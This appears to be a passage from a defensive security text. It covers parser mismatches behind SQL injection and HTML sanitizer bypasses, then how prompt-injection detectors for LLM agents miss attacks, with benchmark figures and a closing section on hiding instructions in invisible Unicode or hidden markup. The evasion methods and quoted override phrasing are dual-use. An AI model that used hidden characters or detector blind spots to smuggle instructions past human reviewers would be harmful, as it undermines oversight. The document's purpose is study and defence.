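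The definition sometimes flags harmless code. If a program writes `WHERE col ` and appends the input `> 5`, the query is valid, but in many SQL grammars no parse-tree node covers just `> 5`. Su and Wassermann had not come across a program that did this. The definition also treats everything the programmer wrote as intended. It requires a grammar, so its equivalent for a language model is unclear.

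### When the client library parses SQL too

Some software emulates prepared statements instead of using the database's own. PDO, one of PHP's most common database libraries, does this for MySQL by default. It finds the placeholders itself, replaces each with an escaped copy of the value, and sends the database one finished string. The PHP manual's statement that the data travels separately from the command is therefore not true in this default mode.

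Finding placeholders is harder than it looks. In the statement below, only the first question mark is a placeholder, because the second is in a comment:

```
SELECT id FROM fruit WHERE name = ? /* is this right? */
```

PDO therefore needs its own SQL scanner to skip comments, strings and quoted names. *A Novel Technique for SQL Injection in PDO's Prepared Statements* (hashkitten, 2025) shows that this scanner and the database sometimes parse the same query differently, which can allow SQL injection.

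MySQL programmers quote column names with backticks. PDO's scanner did not recognize backticks in PHP 8.3 and earlier, so it mistook a question mark inside a quoted name for a placeholder. If a visitor could choose the column, PDO could insert another parameter's value into the middle of the name. PDO had escaped that value for use in a string, but column names follow different rules, so the value could end the name and add SQL to the query. PHP 8.4 recognizes backticks, but an unexpected character in the name can still make the scanner misread it.

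In the older versions, PostgreSQL had a different problem if a programmer had switched emulation on. PDO used the same scanner for every database and treated a backslash as escaping the quotation mark after it, as in MySQL. PostgreSQL normally treats a backslash as an ordinary character, so the two parsed strings as ending in different places. In one of hashkitten's examples, escaping one value with PDO's own function and binding the other to a placeholder allows injection, though each step is correct by itself.

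A program is not exposed to these attacks if its statements contain no visitor text outside the placeholders. Setting `PDO::ATTR_EMULATE_PREPARES` to false also removes the flaw, because the database then parses the statement itself.

### Lengths in the database's own protocol

Even when the database does all the SQL parsing, the application still has to send it the value in a message. *SQL Injection Isn't Dead* (Gerste, 2025) applied the idea of request smuggling to the binary protocols that carry these messages. A PostgreSQL message has a one-byte type, a four-byte length, and then the content, so the length field can hold values only up to 2³² − 1, or about 4 GB.

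Several database drivers, the libraries applications use to communicate with a database, calculated a message's length as an integer wider than four bytes but copied only the lowest four bytes into the message. A length of 2³² + 8 therefore becomes 8. The database reads eight bytes and treats the rest of the visitor's value as new messages, which can contain complete SQL statements. Gerste's first example is in the code that sends the values for a prepared statement, so keeping the value out of the SQL statement does not prevent the attack.

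Gerste reported the flaws in February 2024, and the maintainers of some drivers soon fixed them. RustSec's advisory for Rust users, *Binary Protocol Misinterpretation caused by Truncating or Overflowing Casts* (2024), describes the same error in another driver, sqlx.

| Driver | Language and database | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| pgx | Go, PostgreSQL | 4.18.2 and 5.5.4 |
| pg, pgdriver, pq | Go, PostgreSQL | no fix by February 2025 |
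| Npgsql | C#, PostgreSQL | 8.0.3, and updates to five older series |
| mongodb | Rust, MongoDB | 2.8.2 |
| sqlx | Rust, PostgreSQL | 0.8.1 |

Some languages make the error hard to exploit. A Java string cannot exceed 2³¹ − 1 characters, and Python raises an exception instead of truncating the number.

The attacker has to get more than 4 GB of data into one message, and many websites reject request bodies far smaller than that. Gerste lists several ways around such limits, including compressing the body when the server checks its size before decompressing it, and using WebSockets, which are long-lived connections that many filters do not cover. Harbor, a widely used store for software packages, had disabled its limits, and attackers could exploit its default configuration without logging in until its developers updated pgx.

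Willison (2024), summarizing an earlier version of the talk, names a limit on request size as the current protection, and RustSec also recommends one. Here a rule at the perimeter protects the sink well because a server can count bytes without parsing them, though it has to count them after decompression.

### HTML that a browser parses again

Web pages have a close equivalent of the placeholder. If a script assigns a visitor's text to an element's `textContent`, the browser displays it as text and never parses it as HTML. Many sites, however, let visitors use bold type, links or images. Such a site usually passes the text through a sanitizer, a program that removes dangerous HTML and keeps the rest. On a server, this takes four steps:

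1. The sanitizer parses the text into a tree.
2. It removes dangerous parts of the tree.
3. It writes the tree out as text again.
4. The visitor's browser parses that text into a new tree and displays it.

The sanitizer checks the tree from step 1, but the browser uses the one from step 4. These trees can differ for text such as `<![CDATA[1 > 0 <b>yes</b>]]>`. In XML, everything between `<![CDATA[` and `]]>` is literal text, so a sanitizer that follows this rule finds no tags there. HTML does not allow such sections in ordinary content, so a browser treats the opening as a comment that ends at the first `>`, just after the `1`. It parses the rest as ordinary HTML and shows `yes` in bold. An attacker could replace the bold tag with one that runs a script.

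This happened in HotCRP, the software that many security conferences use to manage submissions. In slides from a 2025 talk, Klein explains that all conferences on the site hotcrp.com share login data, so an attacker could set up a test conference, place a script on its page and collect the passwords of people who logged in there.

Klein and Johns (2024), in *Parse Me, Baby, One More Time*, tested 11 sanitizers in five programming languages with a program that generates hard-to-parse HTML. They automatically bypassed nine of them, in 16 different ways, but not sanitize-html or loofah. All 11 also damaged harmless input. On average, their parse trees were less than 60 percent similar to those of browsers, but the test inputs were deliberately awkward, so ordinary comments would probably fare better.

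Klein's conclusion that server-side sanitization is insecure, broken or both is harsh, but some of the causes are beyond any sanitizer's control. He found HTML that Chrome displayed as text and Firefox ran as code, so a server that sends both browsers the same page cannot parse it the way both do. The `noscript` tag, which holds content for browsers with scripts switched off, caused four bypasses because browsers parse it differently depending on that setting, which the server cannot know. Other causes are easier to fix. Sonar's *Sanitize Client Side* traces many flaws in PHP sanitizers to comments, which HTML5 allows to end in ways that the sanitizers' parsers do not recognize.

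Moving the sanitizer into the browser solves only part of this. DOMPurify, the most common browser sanitizer, uses the browser's own parser but normally returns text, which the browser then has to parse again. Braun points out in *Why the Sanitizer API is just setHTML()* that the two parses also differ in context. Sanitizers usually parse into an empty document, whereas the page inserts the result into a particular element, and the same HTML can mean different things inside different elements. DOMPurify can avoid the second parse by returning the parsed tree itself, but few sites use that option.

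### What browsers now do themselves

The Sanitizer API builds this approach into the browser. A script calls `setHTML()` on an element, and the browser parses the text once, in the context of that element, removes the dangerous parts and inserts the resulting tree. Of the six methods Alfy (2026) lists, three remove anything that could run a script, whatever settings the programmer chooses. The other three, which have "Unsafe" in their names, do not guarantee this. Because the browser that displays the page also cleans it, differences in how Chrome and Firefox parse HTML no longer matter.

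Alfy argues that a sanitizer inside the browser stays in step with the parser by definition. This is true of the HTML parser, but other parts of a browser interpret attributes and web addresses. Searchlight Cyber's *Two Bypasses for Chrome's Sanitizer API* (2026) describes two disagreements of this kind:

- Animations in SVG, a format for drawings, can change a link's address. The API removed any animation whose target had one of two exact names, but Chrome's SVG code also accepted a longer name for the same attribute.
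- The API checked addresses for scripts with Chrome's address parser, which answered "not a script" for any invalid address. When a visitor submitted a form with such an address, Chrome rebuilt the address in a valid form and ran the script.

Chrome 147 fixed both in April 2026. For the animations, its developers replaced the comparison of names with the parser that the SVG code uses. In May 2026 Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7939 chromium-browser* (2026) recorded another flaw in the API, of medium severity, in Chrome versions before 148. The API is new, so researchers will probably find more, but browser updates can fix such flaws without changes to websites.

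A sanitizer protects only the places where programmers remember to use it. Trusted Types, a second browser feature, makes it harder to forget. Once a site turns it on in a response header, risky sinks such as `innerHTML`, the usual way to insert HTML from a script, reject plain strings and accept only typed values created through policies that the site's programmers define. Trusted Types does not sanitize the text itself, and if a policy uses a sanitizer that returns text, the browser still parses that text a second time. Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML* (2026) therefore recommends combining the two features, with a strict policy that allows `setHTML()` and blocks the unsafe ways of inserting HTML.

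| Feature | Chrome | Firefox | Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Types | 83 | 148 | 26 |
| Sanitizer API | 146 | 148 | not confirmed |

Firefox 148, released in February 2026, was the last major browser to add Trusted Types. Wang (2025) announced the change to Mozilla's developers in *Intent to ship*. Web Platform DX's browser-support list, *Sanitizer API*, shows no support in Safari, but it also omits Chrome's support, so its Safari entry may be out of date too. A site that must support browsers without `setHTML()` still needs a sanitizer such as DOMPurify for them, preferably set to return a DOM tree.

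### Hooks inside the running application

Some teams run applications with hundreds of unsafe queries and cannot rewrite them soon, or at all. Runtime application self-protection (RASP) puts a check inside such an application without changing its source code. An agent, a small program that loads with the application, wraps the functions that lead to sinks, such as those that send a query, open a file or start another program. When the application calls one of these functions, the agent's code runs first, receives the actual arguments, and can let the call continue or stop it with an error.

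The agent therefore does not have to predict how the application will decode its input. For example, when an attacker encodes a backslash twice, an agent that wraps the file-opening function receives the path after both decodings, with the backslash in it. The agent also has the web request that led to the call and the line of code that made it, so an alert can point a programmer to the flaw.

For SQL, the agent has to work out which part of a query came from the visitor and whether it changed the query's structure. Su and Wassermann's SQLCheck shows one way to do this, although it is a research prototype that programmers add to the source code by hand. It puts markers around each input, and these stay with the text as the application builds the query. SQLCheck then parses the query with a grammar that allows markers only around permitted forms, so it accepts `cardtype=«2»` but blocks `cardtype=«2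 OR 1=1»`, which does not parse. It removes the markers from queries it lets through.

Su and Wassermann tested SQLCheck on five applications, each in a PHP and a Java version. In each language, it blocked all 18,424 attacks and allowed all 3,824 legitimate requests. The test was fairer because another research group had compiled the inputs from published flaws, but none of the attacks targeted SQLCheck itself. Its markers were random four-letter strings, and an attacker who guessed them could have forged them. Su and Wassermann suggest escaping any marker that appears in the input.

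Each check took between 2.5 and 3.8 milliseconds on average on a 2 GHz laptop processor of the time, when a message typically took 80 to 100 milliseconds to cross the Internet and back. The delay is negligible for one query, but a page that runs 30 queries would take about 90 milliseconds longer. A current processor would be much faster, and a commercial agent does different work, so these figures are only a rough guide to the overhead of RASP. An operator can measure the actual overhead by running the same load test with the agent on and off, and should compare the slowest requests as well as the average.

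A second difficulty is covering every place that runs queries. In the largest of the five applications, an online bookstore, 18 added checks covered 56 such places, because many of those places used a shared function. An agent finds such functions automatically, but only the ones its makers know about. If the application uses an unusual database driver, or code written in another language, its database calls may never reach the agent. An agent without markers may instead search the query for text from the request, but this fails if the application has changed the text, for example by decoding it from Base64.

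An agent that parses SQL can also parse a query differently from the database. Su and Wassermann prove that SQLCheck blocks every injection and no legitimate query, but the proof assumes that SQLCheck and the database use the same grammar. If the database accepts a construct that SQLCheck's grammar lacks, SQLCheck blocks harmless queries that use it. If both accept a query but build different parse trees, an attack can get through. An agent that made PDO's mistake about backslashes in PostgreSQL would have the same problem. Su and Wassermann considered putting the check into the database's own parser, but decided against it because developers often move applications from one database to another and could lose the protection without noticing. Keeping the check outside the database has a similar problem, because the agent's grammar has to change when the database does.

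Some checks don't need such a parser. Before opening a file, an agent can have the operating system resolve the path, then check that the result is in a permitted folder. This is a good reason to trust an agent's file rules more than its SQL rules.

### If the team can change the code, and if it cannot

A team that controls its source code should fix the sinks first. The work is mostly a matter of finding each sink and replacing the unsafe call:

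| Sink | Safer call | What still needs a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Database query | prepared statement that the database itself parses | column and table names; who may see which rows |
| Web page, plain text | `textContent` | nothing for scripts |
| Web page, formatted text | `setHTML()`, with Trusted Types to block other routes | browsers that lack it |
| Other program | a list of arguments instead of one command string | how that program splits its command line |
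| File | a name that the application generates | who may open which file |

The last column matters especially for other programs, because some Windows programs convert their command line and split it again, as Tsai and Splitline showed. Trusted Types will break pages that still assign plain strings. Browsers can report violations without blocking them, so a team can collect reports for a few weeks, rewrite the code they identify, and then enforce Trusted Types. Updating database drivers and limiting the size of decompressed bodies take little work and also protect queries that nobody has rewritten yet.

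A team that cannot change the code, perhaps because the vendor no longer exists, has to rely more on strict parsing, normalization and virtual patches for known flaws at the perimeter. A RASP agent is a good addition because it receives values after the application has decoded them, provided that it supports the application's language and the operator can test it under a realistic load. The team may still be able to replace a driver or change its settings without touching the application's own code.

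The database can also limit what a successful injection achieves. Many applications connect to the database with an account that can read and change everything. If the shop's page for showing cards used an account that could read only the tables it needs, an attacker could still read other customers' cards but could not delete the accounts or add an administrator. The database enforces these permissions on the statement it is about to run, regardless of how that statement was built.

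## Checking whether a prompt-injection detector reads what the model reads

Language models have no equivalent of the placeholder in a prepared statement. Instructions and outside text reach the model together, and nothing reliably marks which parts it should follow. Many operators therefore put a separate detector in front of the model. The detector can miss an attack because it received different text than the model did (a reading gap) or because it received the same text and misclassified it (a judging error). Changing the detector's input can close a reading gap, but fixing a judging error requires changing the classifier.

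### A small classifier in front of a large model

Detectors often protect agents, which are language models that call tools, such as an email search or a payment service, to carry out a user's task. The detector checks the text each tool returns. If the text passes, it joins the model's context, which is the text the model works from. Otherwise, the agent's software drops the text, or stops the task and asks a person.

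Most detectors are small language models that their makers have trained further on labelled examples, so that they output a score between 0 and 1 instead of more text. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compares fifteen of them, with 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A typical detector processes an input in five steps:

1. It cleans up the text, for example by turning capitals into lower case.
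2. Its tokenizer splits the text into tokens.
3. If the tokens do not fit in its input window, it cuts off the rest or divides the text into segments.
4. It computes a score for each segment.
5. It compares the highest score with a threshold, often 0.5, and flags the input if the score is above it.

A tool output of 1,200 tokens splits into segments of 512, 512 and 176 tokens. If their scores are 0.02, 0.91 and 0.04, the highest is 0.91 and the detector flags the whole output.

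Ten of Liu's fifteen detectors have a window of 512 tokens, one has 1,024 and four have 2,048. Eleven cut off longer inputs, and four score them in segments. The protected model usually accepts far more text. *Prompt Overflow* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives 400,000 tokens as the limit for OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

The detector and the model can differ at each stage:

| Stage | Typical detector | Protected model | Possible reading gap |
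|---|---|---|---|
| Serialization | may receive a bare value | receives a record in YAML or JSON | line breaks, escapes and field names differ |
| Clean-up | may change case or replace characters | may follow other rules | the detector scores text that the model never receives |
| Tokenization | its own vocabulary | another vocabulary | characters missing from one vocabulary may disappear |
| Length | 512 to 2,048 tokens | up to hundreds of thousands | text goes unchecked, or the detector never scores it as a whole |
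| Language | often mostly English training | many languages | the detector receives fragments it cannot use |

Serialization, which writes a tool's result out as text, usually in JSON or YAML, can change what an attacker wrote before the model receives it, even when nobody has tried to disguise anything. Liu first labelled test outputs by searching them for the exact attack that the test had inserted. The test software wrote its outputs in YAML, which breaks long lines differently and escapes some characters, so the search missed every output that carried one of the attack types. A classifier should tolerate a moved line break better than an exact search does.

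Clean-up rules can have a large effect on a model's tokens and accuracy. *Manacá-1B* (2026) describes a Portuguese language model whose tokenizer lower-cases text and applies compatibility normalization. When its developers converted the model to another file format, the new tokenizer lacked both steps and produced different tokens from the original on all five test sentences. The model's accuracy on a language test was 25.0 percent with the faulty tokenizer and 45.3 percent with a corrected one. The test did not involve a detector, but a detector and a model with different clean-up rules can likewise turn the same text into different tokens. Clean-up also affects characters that people cannot see, which the next section covers.

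Two tokenizers can split the same text differently. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) compared the tokenizers of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, and DeBERTa, a small language model on which many detectors are built. A sequence of 20 DeBERTa tokens became about 35 Llama Guard tokens. The test used random sequences, and the counts would probably differ less on ordinary prose. Different splitting does not necessarily mean that a detector and a model read different text, since both tokenizers may preserve every letter. But if a tokenizer replaces unfamiliar characters with an "unknown" marker, its classifier cannot recover them.

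A detector that cuts off long inputs has the same problem as the firewall's buffer, because the model acts on text that the detector never checked. Scoring the input in segments covers all of it, but Zhou and colleagues found that this can miss an attack that the model follows when it receives the whole text.

Language also affects how much text fits in a window. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) reports that Kurdish text takes 3.87 times as many tokens as English with an older OpenAI tokenizer and 2.33 times as many with a newer one. If a detector's tokenizer behaves similarly, a 512-token window of Kurdish holds only about as much text as 130 to 220 tokens of English.

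### Giving the detector the model's text

A tester can find out which fault caused a miss by giving the detector the same text in the form the model receives and checking whether the miss persists. This takes four steps.

1. Log the outside text just before it enters the model's tokenizer, and log what the detector received for the same item. Compare the two.
2. Convert the detector's tokens back into text. If characters or the end of the text are missing, the classifier never received them.
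3. Take an attack that the detector missed and submit the logged model-side version, with the whole attack inside one window.
4. Make the same change to several hundred harmless inputs, and reset the threshold so that the false-positive rate is the same as before.

If the detector now flags the attack, it missed it before because it was reading different text from the model. The operator can usually fix this by moving the detector to a later point in the software or changing its settings. If the detector still passes the attack, it has misclassified the text.

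The fourth step guards against a change that raises every score. One of Liu's detectors, Sheltron, accepts a label for a text's source. Labelling tool outputs as tool results instead of "other" cut its false-positive rate on one set of harmless outputs from 85.6 to 4.4 percent, without any change to the text. Someone who applied such a change only to the missed attacks could mistake a general shift in scores for a fix.

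The test is less conclusive for languages that the detector handles badly. Kurdish text may convert to tokens and back without error, yet the classifier may have been trained on too little Kurdish to use those tokens. The tester can translate the missed attack and some harmless texts into English and score them all again. If the detector can then distinguish the attack from the harmless texts, the language is the likely cause, although translation can also make an attack blunter and so easier to detect.

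Detectors also usually lack the user's request, which the model has. An instruction to delete a file is harmless if it repeats the user's request but may otherwise be an attack. If a detector accepts the request as extra input, the tester can vary the request too.

### Fifteen detectors on replayed tool calls

Liu's comparison comes close to applying this test on a large scale. It uses AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks for an agent in a simulated office, travel service, bank and messaging system. AgentDojo includes the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls without a language model and collected 339 tool outputs, all harmless because nobody had inserted an attack. Liu then placed an attack wherever an outsider could write, such as the description of a calendar event, ran the same calls again, and counted every output that differed from the clean version as injected.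 Three types of attack yielded 432 injected and 585 harmless outputs.

Liu repeated the procedure on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline and returns JSON. There, Liu added the attacks to product names. The third benchmark, BIPIA, hides attacks in emails, tables and answers to programming questions. For each benchmark, Liu set every detector's threshold so that the detector flagged 1 percent of the harmless texts, then measured how many attacks it caught. The last two columns show false alarms at each detector's default threshold.

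| Detector | Caught: AgentDojo | Caught: τ-bench | Caught: BIPIA | False alarms: AgentDojo | False alarms: τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 29.5% | 11.0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 30.1% | 66.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 6.5% | 46.2% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
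| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

PIGuard ranked first of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. Kendall's τ between the two benchmarks' rankings was 0.01, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Between AgentDojo and τ-bench it was 0.28, too low to rule out chance. Rankings by false alarms were more stable; τ was 0.67 between AgentDojo and τ-bench. Mozilla.ai concluded in 2025, from BIPIA's emails and tables, that PIGuard detects prompt injections effectively. An operator who relied on that conclusion to protect an agent like AgentDojo's would have chosen one of the weakest detectors.

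PIGuard's misses on AgentDojo look like judging errors. It received each output exactly as AgentDojo formats it for the agent, so serialization cannot explain them. When Liu removed the YAML field names and left only the values, PIGuard still caught just 3.0 percent of attacks. Truncation is harder to exclude, because PIGuard cuts off its input at 512 tokens and Liu does not report how many attacks lay beyond that point. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 73.1 percent of the injected outputs and 20.0 percent of the harmless ones. Raising the threshold reduced detection to 2.1 percent without changing the text PIGuard received, so truncation cannot explain that drop. PIGuard's main fault was that it scored some harmless outputs as high as attacks. For example, it gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a bank's message that a password had been updated.

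The 2.1 percent figure is fragile. Judging by the counts, the 585 harmless outputs are 195 different ones, each counted once per attack type. Flagging two of the 195 exceeds the 1 percent limit, so a couple of badly scored outputs can determine the threshold for the whole test. Against five other types of attack, PIGuard caught 7.9 percent, while Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught 78.8 percent. PIGuard is therefore clearly weak on AgentDojo, though the exact size of the weakness is uncertain.

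Training explains much of the pattern. PIGuard's published training data includes 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. Liu tested it only on BIPIA attacks that were not in that data, but these appeared in the same kinds of emails and tables. PIGuard had also trained on 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu inserted into τ-bench, but only as short prompts. It caught 52.1 percent of the outputs containing attacks it had trained on and 55.8 percent of those containing attacks it had not. The second figure is rough because it covers only nine attacks, but there is no sign that recognizing an attack's wording helped. Horizon-Labs had trained on instructions hidden in documents and tool responses. Liu searched five of its training datasets and found no attacks from the benchmarks, yet Horizon-Labs led on both agent benchmarks.

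Adding the user's request did not close the gap. Liu gave two general-purpose models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the request and one tool output, and asked whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. The models caught between 54 and 78 percent of the attacks on the two agent benchmarks, more than most of the small detectors but less than the best. Sheltron has an input for the user's goal, though its documentation does not describe this use. With the request in that input, its catch rate on AgentDojo fell from 20.1 to 9.0 percent.

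Both agent benchmarks are simulations, and Liu chose where to put the attacks in τ-bench. All the attacks were fixed texts, and an attacker who targets one detector would evade it more often, so Liu treats the catch rates as upper bounds.

### Disguised characters, JSON wrappers and other languages

A detector with a serious gap in clean-up or tokenization should miss more attacks when their characters change. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested seven detectors on 405 attacks with disguised characters. Some replaced letters with digits, some used look-alike letters from other alphabets, and some contained zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen. The four detectors that the researchers had not trained themselves caught about as many of these as of the attacks in the main test:

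| Detector | Main test | Disguised characters |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 85.8% | 90.6% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 94.4% | 97.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 36.9% | 32.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 42.0% | 48.4% |

These results show no large reading gap, but they cannot rule one out. Shire and Kim report a single figure for the three disguises together, so a detector could miss every zero-width attack and make up for it by catching more of the others. The 405 attacks are a selection from the main test, so the two columns cover different mixtures of attacks. The test included no protected model, so it does not show whether a model would have followed the disguised instructions. Prompt Guard 2's misses are mostly judging errors, because it also let through nearly two thirds of the attacks in the main test, where most of the text was undisguised.

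PIDS-Bench provides better evidence about harmless text. Shire and Kim collected 1,472 harmless prompts on subjects close to security, such as a question about why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky. Their strongest detector, a DeBERTa model they trained, classified the main test almost perfectly but flagged 38.3 percent of these prompts. When they wrapped a selection of such prompts in JSON to resemble tool output, which added no harmful meaning, it flagged 71.9 percent. Liu found a similar effect with PIGuard, whose false-positive rate on AgentDojo fell from 20.0 to 6.7 percent without the YAML field names.

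A higher threshold would not have helped much, because 32.1 percent of the harmless prompts in one run scored 0.9 or more. After Shire and Kim added 419 harmless examples to the training data, the DeBERTa detector's false-positive rate fell from 48.1 to 0.1 percent on the prompts they had written themselves, but only from 31.4 to 31.0 percent on those from public collections. Like PIGuard on BIPIA, the detector did well on the kind of text it had trained on.

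Single words can also cause false alarms. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) inserted words that are common in attacks, such as `sudo` and `override`, into harmless prompts and tested several kinds of defence, including separate detectors. In some defences, one such word raised false refusals by up to 50 percent, while a random technical term of similar length did not.

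Rassul and Rashid tested two detectors in English, Kurdish and Arabic, on 284 attacks and 177 harmless texts:

| Detector | Measure | English | Kurdish | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | attacks caught | 44.6% | 97.6% | 74.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | false alarms | 2.1% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | attacks caught | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | false alarms | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

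ProtectAI's detector flags twice as many attacks in Kurdish as in English, but it flags harmless Kurdish text just as often as Kurdish attacks, so its alarms don't help an operator tell the two apart. This fits a reading gap, in which the detector cannot represent Kurdish usefully. Rassul and Rashid did not examine its tokens or try translated texts, so a judging error remains possible. Either way, the detector would be useless to an operator with Kurdish users, because it would block almost everything those users sent.

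Prompt Guard 2 missed almost 99 percent of the English attacks too, so its results don't support the paper's description of both detectors as collapsing outside English. Most of those attacks were ordinary English sentences, so its failure is a judging error and isn't evidence of a problem with Kurdish or Arabic. It caught 69.4 percent of the attacks in AgentDojo. Many of those address the model directly and tell it to ignore its earlier instructions, whereas many of Rassul and Rashid's simply ask for an action, such as sending all contacts to an outside address. Prompt Guard 2 may therefore depend on the explicit wording.

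The studies document judging errors well but reading gaps poorly. Only Zhou and colleagues' result on segments shows a clear reading gap between a detector and a model. This is partly because most researchers submit text straight to the detector, and a test without a protected model cannot expose a difference between the two. An operator's own logs may therefore contain reading gaps that no published benchmark would find.

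### Ten injected outputs among 10,000

A false-positive rate of 1 percent sounds low, but attacks are rare. Suppose that an agent receives 10,000 tool outputs, of which 10 contain an injection, and that its detector performs like Prompt Guard 2 on AgentDojo:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Harmless | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |

The detector catches about 7 of 10 attacks (69.4 percent) and flags about 100 of 9,990 harmless outputs (1 percent). About one in 15 of its 107 alarms is real. Shire and Kim found a similar rate for their DeBERTa detector, with 7.0 percent of alarms being real when one input in 1,000 is an attack.

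A higher catch rate would barely change this. Even if the detector caught all 10 attacks, 10 of 110 alarms would be real, or one in 11. For half the alarms to be real at the original catch rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.07 percent, or 7 false alarms in 9,990.

Published tests are too small to confirm such a rate. Horizon-Labs raised no false alarms on AgentDojo's 339 clean outputs. A detector with a true false-positive rate of 0.9 percent would still have about a 5 percent chance of the same result, by the formula for clean runs in the section on testing firewalls. Confirming a rate below 0.07 percent with 95 percent confidence takes about 4,300 harmless outputs without a false alarm. An operator can collect that many from ordinary use, provided that someone checks that they are harmless.

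Users lose a larger share of tasks than the false-positive rate suggests, because a task usually involves several tool outputs and one false alarm can stop it. If a task has k outputs and each has a chance f of a false alarm, the chance that the task stops is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ, assuming that the alarms are independent. AgentDojo has about 3.5 outputs per task, so a false-positive rate of 1 percent would stop about 3.5 percent of tasks. For ProtectAI v2, which has a rate of 30.1 percent, the formula predicts 71 percent, and Liu measured 69.1 percent.

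How much this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. A security team could look through 107 alarms a week. But if the software silently drops flagged text, it discards about 100 harmless results for every 7 attacks it stops, and users may not know why the agent failed.

### What detectors are good for

The catch rates above also apply only to attackers who do not adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against three of the four published detectors tested. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that for some contrived models, no filter with much less computing power than the model can catch every harmful prompt.

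Detectors still have practical advantages. They need little compute, since even the largest of Liu's fifteen has a fraction of the parameters of a general-purpose model. Operators can put one in front of a model they reach only through a vendor's service and cannot retrain. When a new attack circulates, they can quickly retrain or replace the detector without changing the model or retesting the whole agent, much as a firewall operator writes a virtual patch. Nasr and colleagues themselves consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, as one part of a broader defence.

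An operator who wants a detector should choose one trained on text similar to what it will screen. In Liu's comparison, Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender caught more than 70 percent of the attacks on both agent benchmarks with few false alarms, but both missed most injections that asked the model to do an unrelated but harmless task. The operator should also test detectors on their own data, because format strongly affects the scores. Measuring false alarms takes little compute, since replaying an agent's past tool calls requires no language model.

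If the detector screens each output after serialization, on the exact string that will enter the model's context, format differences cannot cause it to miss an attack. Its tokenizer, window and training are still separate from the model's, unless it works from the model's own activations.

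## Handling text that a model reads and a person does not see

A person who checks text before a language model acts on it can also miss part of what the model reads. The screen shows the text after fonts and styling have been applied, while the model receives the underlying characters, including any that the screen leaves out. An attacker can put instructions in those hidden characters. This may mislead a maintainer who looks over a bug report before an agent works on it, or a user who asks an assistant to summarize a harmless-looking email.

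### Characters that fonts do not draw

Unicode has several kinds of characters with no visible shape, and each has an ordinary use.

Tag characters are an invisible copy of the basic English letters, digits and punctuation. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* explains that they began as markers for a text's language and now modify certain other characters. The Scottish flag emoji, for example, is a black flag followed by tag characters that spell a code for the region. Because the copy includes the whole alphabet, anyone can write sentences with tag characters. Programs should display nothing for them, but some don't follow this rule. A commenter on Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* (2024) reported that Chrome showed them as a row of stray symbols.

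Zero-width characters control how software joins letters or where it may break a line. Persian uses the zero-width non-joiner to keep two letters apart within a word. Some Indic scripts use the zero-width joiner to set a letter's form, and emoji use it to combine several people into one family emoji. Zero-width characters do not correspond to letters, so a message hidden in them must be encoded.

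Variation selectors choose between versions of the character before them, such as a plain or a coloured heart. Attackers can encode a message in a long row of them attached to a single emoji. According to FireTail's *Peek-A-Boo! 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* (2026), a human reviewer does not see the message.

Text-direction controls help programs display documents that mix Arabic or Hebrew with English. They leave the letters visible but can make a person read the letters in a different order than software processes them.

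All of these characters can reach a model because tokenizers usually keep characters that fonts don't display. Many tokenizers split a character into bytes when they have no token for it, so one invisible character may become up to four tokens. Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026), in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, tested 130 invisible characters on ten tokenizers. Nine kept every character, and the tenth, from Google's older T5 model, ignored six.

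The characters also survive most steps on the way to the tokenizer. Wikipedia and GitHub pages preserved all 130. Reddit and LinkedIn did too, though their page source spelled many of them as numeric codes. PDF files kept only 20 with one font and two with another. However, *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless, 2026) reports recovering a hidden message in tag characters from a PDF export, as well as from Word, Google Docs, email and Slack. The PDF result probably depends on the software that creates the file, so operators have to test the route their own documents take. Compatibility normalization, which can turn harmless characters into dangerous ones behind a firewall, does not remove these characters either.

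### Markup that hides ordinary letters

Text can also be invisible because of the markup around it. A web page or email can contain white letters on a white background, letters one pixel high, or comments that browsers never display. Pages also include descriptions for search engines and other software. A program that prepares a page for a model often deletes the tags and keeps the text between them. This removes the styling that made the letters white, so the model receives them as ordinary text.

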